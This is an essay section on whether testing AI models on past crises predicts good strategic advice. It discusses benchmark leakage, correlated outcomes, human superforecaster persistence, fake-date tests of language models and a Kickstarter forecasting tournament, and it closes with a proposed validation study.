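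Questions that people write afterwards from news reports are flawed in a different way, because their details can hint at the answer. The news mostly covers things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One question in a published set was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set correctly. Historical cases can easily have the same flaw. A tester who asks whether the Soviets will offer to remove their missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba gives away much of the answer.

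Models may also copy human forecasts, which are often in their training text or search results. A model that does this can match the crowd without being able to forecast on its own. Zhang and Stadie's corrected scores are meant to remove the benefit of remembered outcomes, not to address these problems. Paleka and colleagues claim that the flaws make other researchers' good results hard to trust, but not that the flaws explain those results.

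### One run of history

Even with fair questions, a test can reward luck if the answers depend on the same event. Suppose a test asks for many forecasts of American policy in 2025, made as of September 2024, two months before a presidential election that either party is equally likely to win. Each policy has a 90% chance of being adopted if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An adviser that accounts for both outcomes says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). An adviser that assumes the first party will win says 90% every time, and its average score is 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses.

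Over many elections the gambler would average 0.41, much worse than the honest adviser. But a test covers only one election, and half the time the gambler will score much better. If a tester compares twenty models, and some bet on each party, a gambler will always rank first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. It is unclear whether current models do anything similar, but a model can get the same benefit from a bias that happens to suit the period.

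The Cold War is a particularly poor source of test cases. Because it ended without a nuclear war, an adviser that assumes opponents always back down in time would do well on the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and every other confrontation between the superpowers. Deterrence may have been as reliable as this adviser assumes, or the world may have been lucky. More cases from the same forty years will not settle which, because we know that civilisation survived all of them.

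Asking more questions about each case adds less than it seems to. If n answers have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester asks five questions about each of twenty decisions, and answers about the same decision have a correlation of 0.5. Each set of five is then worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent questions. The full test of 100 questions provides about as much information as 33 independent ones, and less if the decisions themselves have a common cause.

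Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own as-of date, so that a single election or pandemic cannot determine the result. For strategic advice, this means including both eras that ended well and eras that ended badly. An adviser that assumes opponents always back down would score well on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but very badly on July 1914.

### People who stay good at forecasting

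The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from human forecasters in a tournament on world politics that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put its most accurate 2% of forecasters each year into special teams and called them superforecasters. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the results had all been luck.

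Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that the superforecasters as a group did not fall back towards the average at all. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 implies that the top 2% should fall from an average of about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean to about 1.6 the next year. The special teams probably made up the difference, since their members shared information and worked with other strong forecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that the project partly discovered its superforecasters and partly created them.

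A later IARPA competition gave lower figures. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used forecasters' earlier records to predict their accuracy on new questions. The first season had 188 questions and relied on volunteers. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.28 when they measured past accuracy with a simple average, and 0.41 when they adjusted for how hard each question was and how early people had answered. In the second season, which had 398 questions and paid workers, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.55.

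The adjustment matters because forecasts usually become easier as the deadline approaches. An adviser forecasting the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis from 27 October 1962 has an easier task than one forecasting it from 20 October, so a ranking that ignores the date will favour the first adviser.

These records also took many questions to build. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers to set at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, then pick the top 2% of forecasters. Fewer questions can still help, since in Himmelstein and colleagues' data, past performance was a better guide than tests of intelligence and thinking style once 20 questions had resolved. But in the first season, the number of forecasts a person had made was the best single predictor before 40 questions, ahead of their accuracy. A tester with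 a dozen famous crises therefore has a weak basis for judging who is skilled.

The tournaments support the second step of the inference only for similar questions over short periods. Forecasters faced the same kinds of question from one year to the next, nearly all of which resolved in under a year, and they could read the current news. Kokotajlo notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five or ten. The tournaments did not test whether skill on questions about 1962, for example, carries over to a different century.

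### Models know the past better than the future

A language model's skill on past crises may not carry over to future ones, although the model does not get tired or lose interest as a person can. Even a model that does not know how a past crisis ended has background knowledge that it will lack in a future one. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, call the resulting error context bias. For example, a model might know Khrushchev's speeches up to October 1962 almost by heart, but know next to nothing about a foreign minister who took office last month.

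They designed two tests for economic forecasts. In the first, a model gets a few real statistics from, say, May 2005 and forecasts the US interest rate a year later, with instructions to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. It then gets the same statistics and instructions, but is told that the current date is far in the future. A model that follows the instructions should give the same range of forecasts both times. In their example with the true date, the Kimi K2 model cited rate rises from the 1990s and correctly forecast a rate of 5%, but one correct forecast doesn't show whether the model used later knowledge.

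The second test moves the knowledge limit forward to the date of the statistics, so the model is allowed to use what it knows about the period. If a model has passed the first test, a difference between its results with the true and false dates in the second test is evidence of context bias.

None of the models passed either test. Because they all failed the first, the second cannot separate context bias from ordinary leakage. Eliseev and Seleznev also tried only one prompt, a strict one, and another might work better. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat a model's accuracy on past periods as an estimate of its accuracy on future ones. Search would restore some of the missing background, though nobody has yet written histories or memoirs of a new crisis.

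Another problem is that developers keep replacing their models, so a model's record from last year, unlike a person's, may belong to a version that nobody uses any more. A tournament in late 2025 showed that similar names are a poor guide to whether an older version's record still applies to a newer one.

### Thirty ventures with no known ending

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided hindsight by using events that were still under way. They chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, all launched after the training cutoffs of all nineteen models they tested. From 31 October to 2 November 2025, the models predicted which projects would raise the most. The team published the predictions online before anyone knew the results.

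The models read summaries of about 500 words that left out names, amounts raised and comments from backers. They compared two projects at a time. The 30 projects form 435 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by the number of comparisons they won.

The team gave the same comparisons to 346 managers, who each judged three pairs. It then combined their answers into a single ranking. Three investors with business school training also ranked all 30 projects, on camera and without any technology. The table shows how well some of the rankings matched the money raised.

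| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

This is strong evidence that the best models had foresight about these projects, since they could not have remembered the outcomes. It is weaker evidence that these models beat skilled people, because there were only three investors, all current students or recent graduates without proven records of picking ventures. The gap between Gemini and the best investor could also be due to chance (p = 0.063), though the gap between Gemini and the managers almost certainly was not.

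The team then repeated the exercise with 26 new projects, using only models. The models' rankings in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.54. Gemini's score fell from 0.74 to about 0.63, and the version of GPT-5 with the most reasoning scored about 0.69. The second set was harder because more of its projects raised almost nothing, but we should also expect a winner's score to fall in the next round if it won partly through luck. So the models' skill lasted reasonably well across a few weeks, on the same website and with the same kind of project.

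Models from the same family did not always perform alike. Most versions of GPT-5 ranked the projects almost identically, but the smallest, GPT-5 Nano, agreed with them much less and did substantially worse. Gemini's Pro and Flash versions also differed greatly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the models in the tournament. These may well be better, but their foresight needs to be tested separately.

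### Why picking winners is not yet advice

Forecasters in the tournament only had to predict what would happen. Picking a project did not change how much it raised, so they never had to predict what would happen if someone acted differently, which was the main thing Kennedy needed to know in the missile crisis.

Skill at plain forecasting may not come from the knowledge needed to give good advice. The Good Judgment Project taught forecasters several principles and had them note which ones they used. According to Kokotajlo, only one was associated with significantly better forecasts: starting from comparison classes, or how often similar things have happened before. That is an excellent way to predict whether a dispute will end in war. But as in the example of the 100 disputes, an adviser that relies on how often past air strikes succeeded can forecast other leaders' strikes well and still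 give bad advice about whether to order one.

Claims about policies are also harder to score. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a prediction such as "if we go down path x, this outcome might happen" is almost impossible to prove wrong, partly because other conditions never stay the same. They suggest having supporters of rival policies compete on forecasts that can be scored. If people who favour firmness towards an opponent keep forecasting its behaviour better than people who favour concessions, that is some reason to trust their view of the opponent, but the evidence is indirect because they may just be better at using base rates.

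Most of the direct evidence comes from games, and it is discouraging. In CivWorldBench, the strategy-game test described at the start, good forecasters did not reliably predict the effects of a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* found some correlation between forecasting a game and forecasting real events, but it did not compare models on real interventions. The third step of the inference therefore has the least support.

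Forecasting what each option would cause is only part of an adviser's work, because someone also has to think of the options. Csaszar and colleagues cite critics such as Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger, who argue that new strategies come more from new theories about cause and effect than from analysing existing data. The tournament could not test this, because every forecaster received the same 30 projects. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, an adviser limited to comparing a blockade with an air strike could not have suggested offering to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

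An adviser also has to know which mistakes matter. Csaszar and colleagues compared the amount raised by each forecaster's top five picks with the amount raised by the five most successful projects. The managers' picks raised 85% as much and the best investor's only 50%, although the investor's overall ranking was much more accurate. The managers had mostly misordered the mediocre projects, while the investor had left some of the most successful ones out of the top five.

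That result depends on very few projects. The biggest raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total by the paper's figures, so missing it would cost more than the difference between the managers and the investor. But the results of strategic decisions often depend on a few cases too. An adviser that is slightly wrong about twenty trade disputes and right about the one that leads to war is more useful than one with the opposite record, though the average Brier score would probably favour the second.

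The aim in the tournament was also fixed, because everyone was predicting money, while an adviser to a foreign ministry has to weigh several aims.

Finally, other people react to what a government does, whereas Kickstarter backers do not study a forecaster's ranking and change their plans to defeat it. Csaszar and colleagues want future tests to include competitors and regulators who respond, as well as decisions such as acquisitions, where the result depends partly on how well the company carries out its plan. Both response and execution matter in a blockade, which can fail because the other side finds a way around it or because a nervous captain fires too soon. If rival governments come to use the same models, an opponent may even be able to ask the adviser what it would recommend.

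### A study that would settle the matter

To find out whether past cases are worth using, researchers would have to test the same advisers on past decisions and then on decisions that are still open. Nobody seems to have done this for strategic advice.

The researchers would first freeze the advisers, keeping each model, prompt and search tool unchanged. The advisers should include weak and strong models, people, and simple rules such as "recommend whatever was done last time". Each would work through past decisions from several periods, with the precautions against leakage and hindsight described earlier. The researchers would publish the advisers' scores before the second part began.

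For the second part, a ministry or a group of companies would supply a list of coming decisions, chosen before anyone knew which would turn out to be important. Every adviser would get the same dossier and aims. It would then register the following with a date stamp, as Csaszar and colleagues did with their predictions:

- its recommendation, which may be an option nobody has listed
- the probability of each important result under every serious option
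- forecasts of facts that will come out whichever option the leaders choose
- what new information would change its mind

Graders would mark the reasoning immediately, before anyone knew the outcome. The researchers would score the forecasts as results came in. For routine decisions, they could also run a randomised trial like the one in Dane County, randomly assigning which adviser's recommendation the officials see. Comparing the results would show whether better advisers lead to better decisions.

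The analysis should treat the four steps separately. If high scores on past cases correlate with accurate forecasts of open questions but not with useful recommendations, a ministry could use the past cases to choose a forecaster and choose an adviser some other way.

The study would need many advisers. With 20, an observed correlation of 0.5 between past scores and later ones would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, so past scores could be anything from a nearly useless predictor to an excellent one. With 100, the interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. Twenty versions of one model would not count as twenty advisers, because they make too many of the same mistakes.

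In the Kickstarter tournament, models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, explained about a third of the variation in their accuracy. Anyone can look up such scores for free. If scores on past decisions predict good advice no better than this, the work of compiling dossiers and recruiting historians is hard to justify as a way to choose between models.

Many strategic decisions take years to show results, and by then most ministries will have moved on to newer models. It would still be worth scoring the old models' advice once the results are known, because the study would show how often the adviser that did better on past cases also did better on cases whose outcomes were not yet known. A ministry could use that figure when it tests future models.
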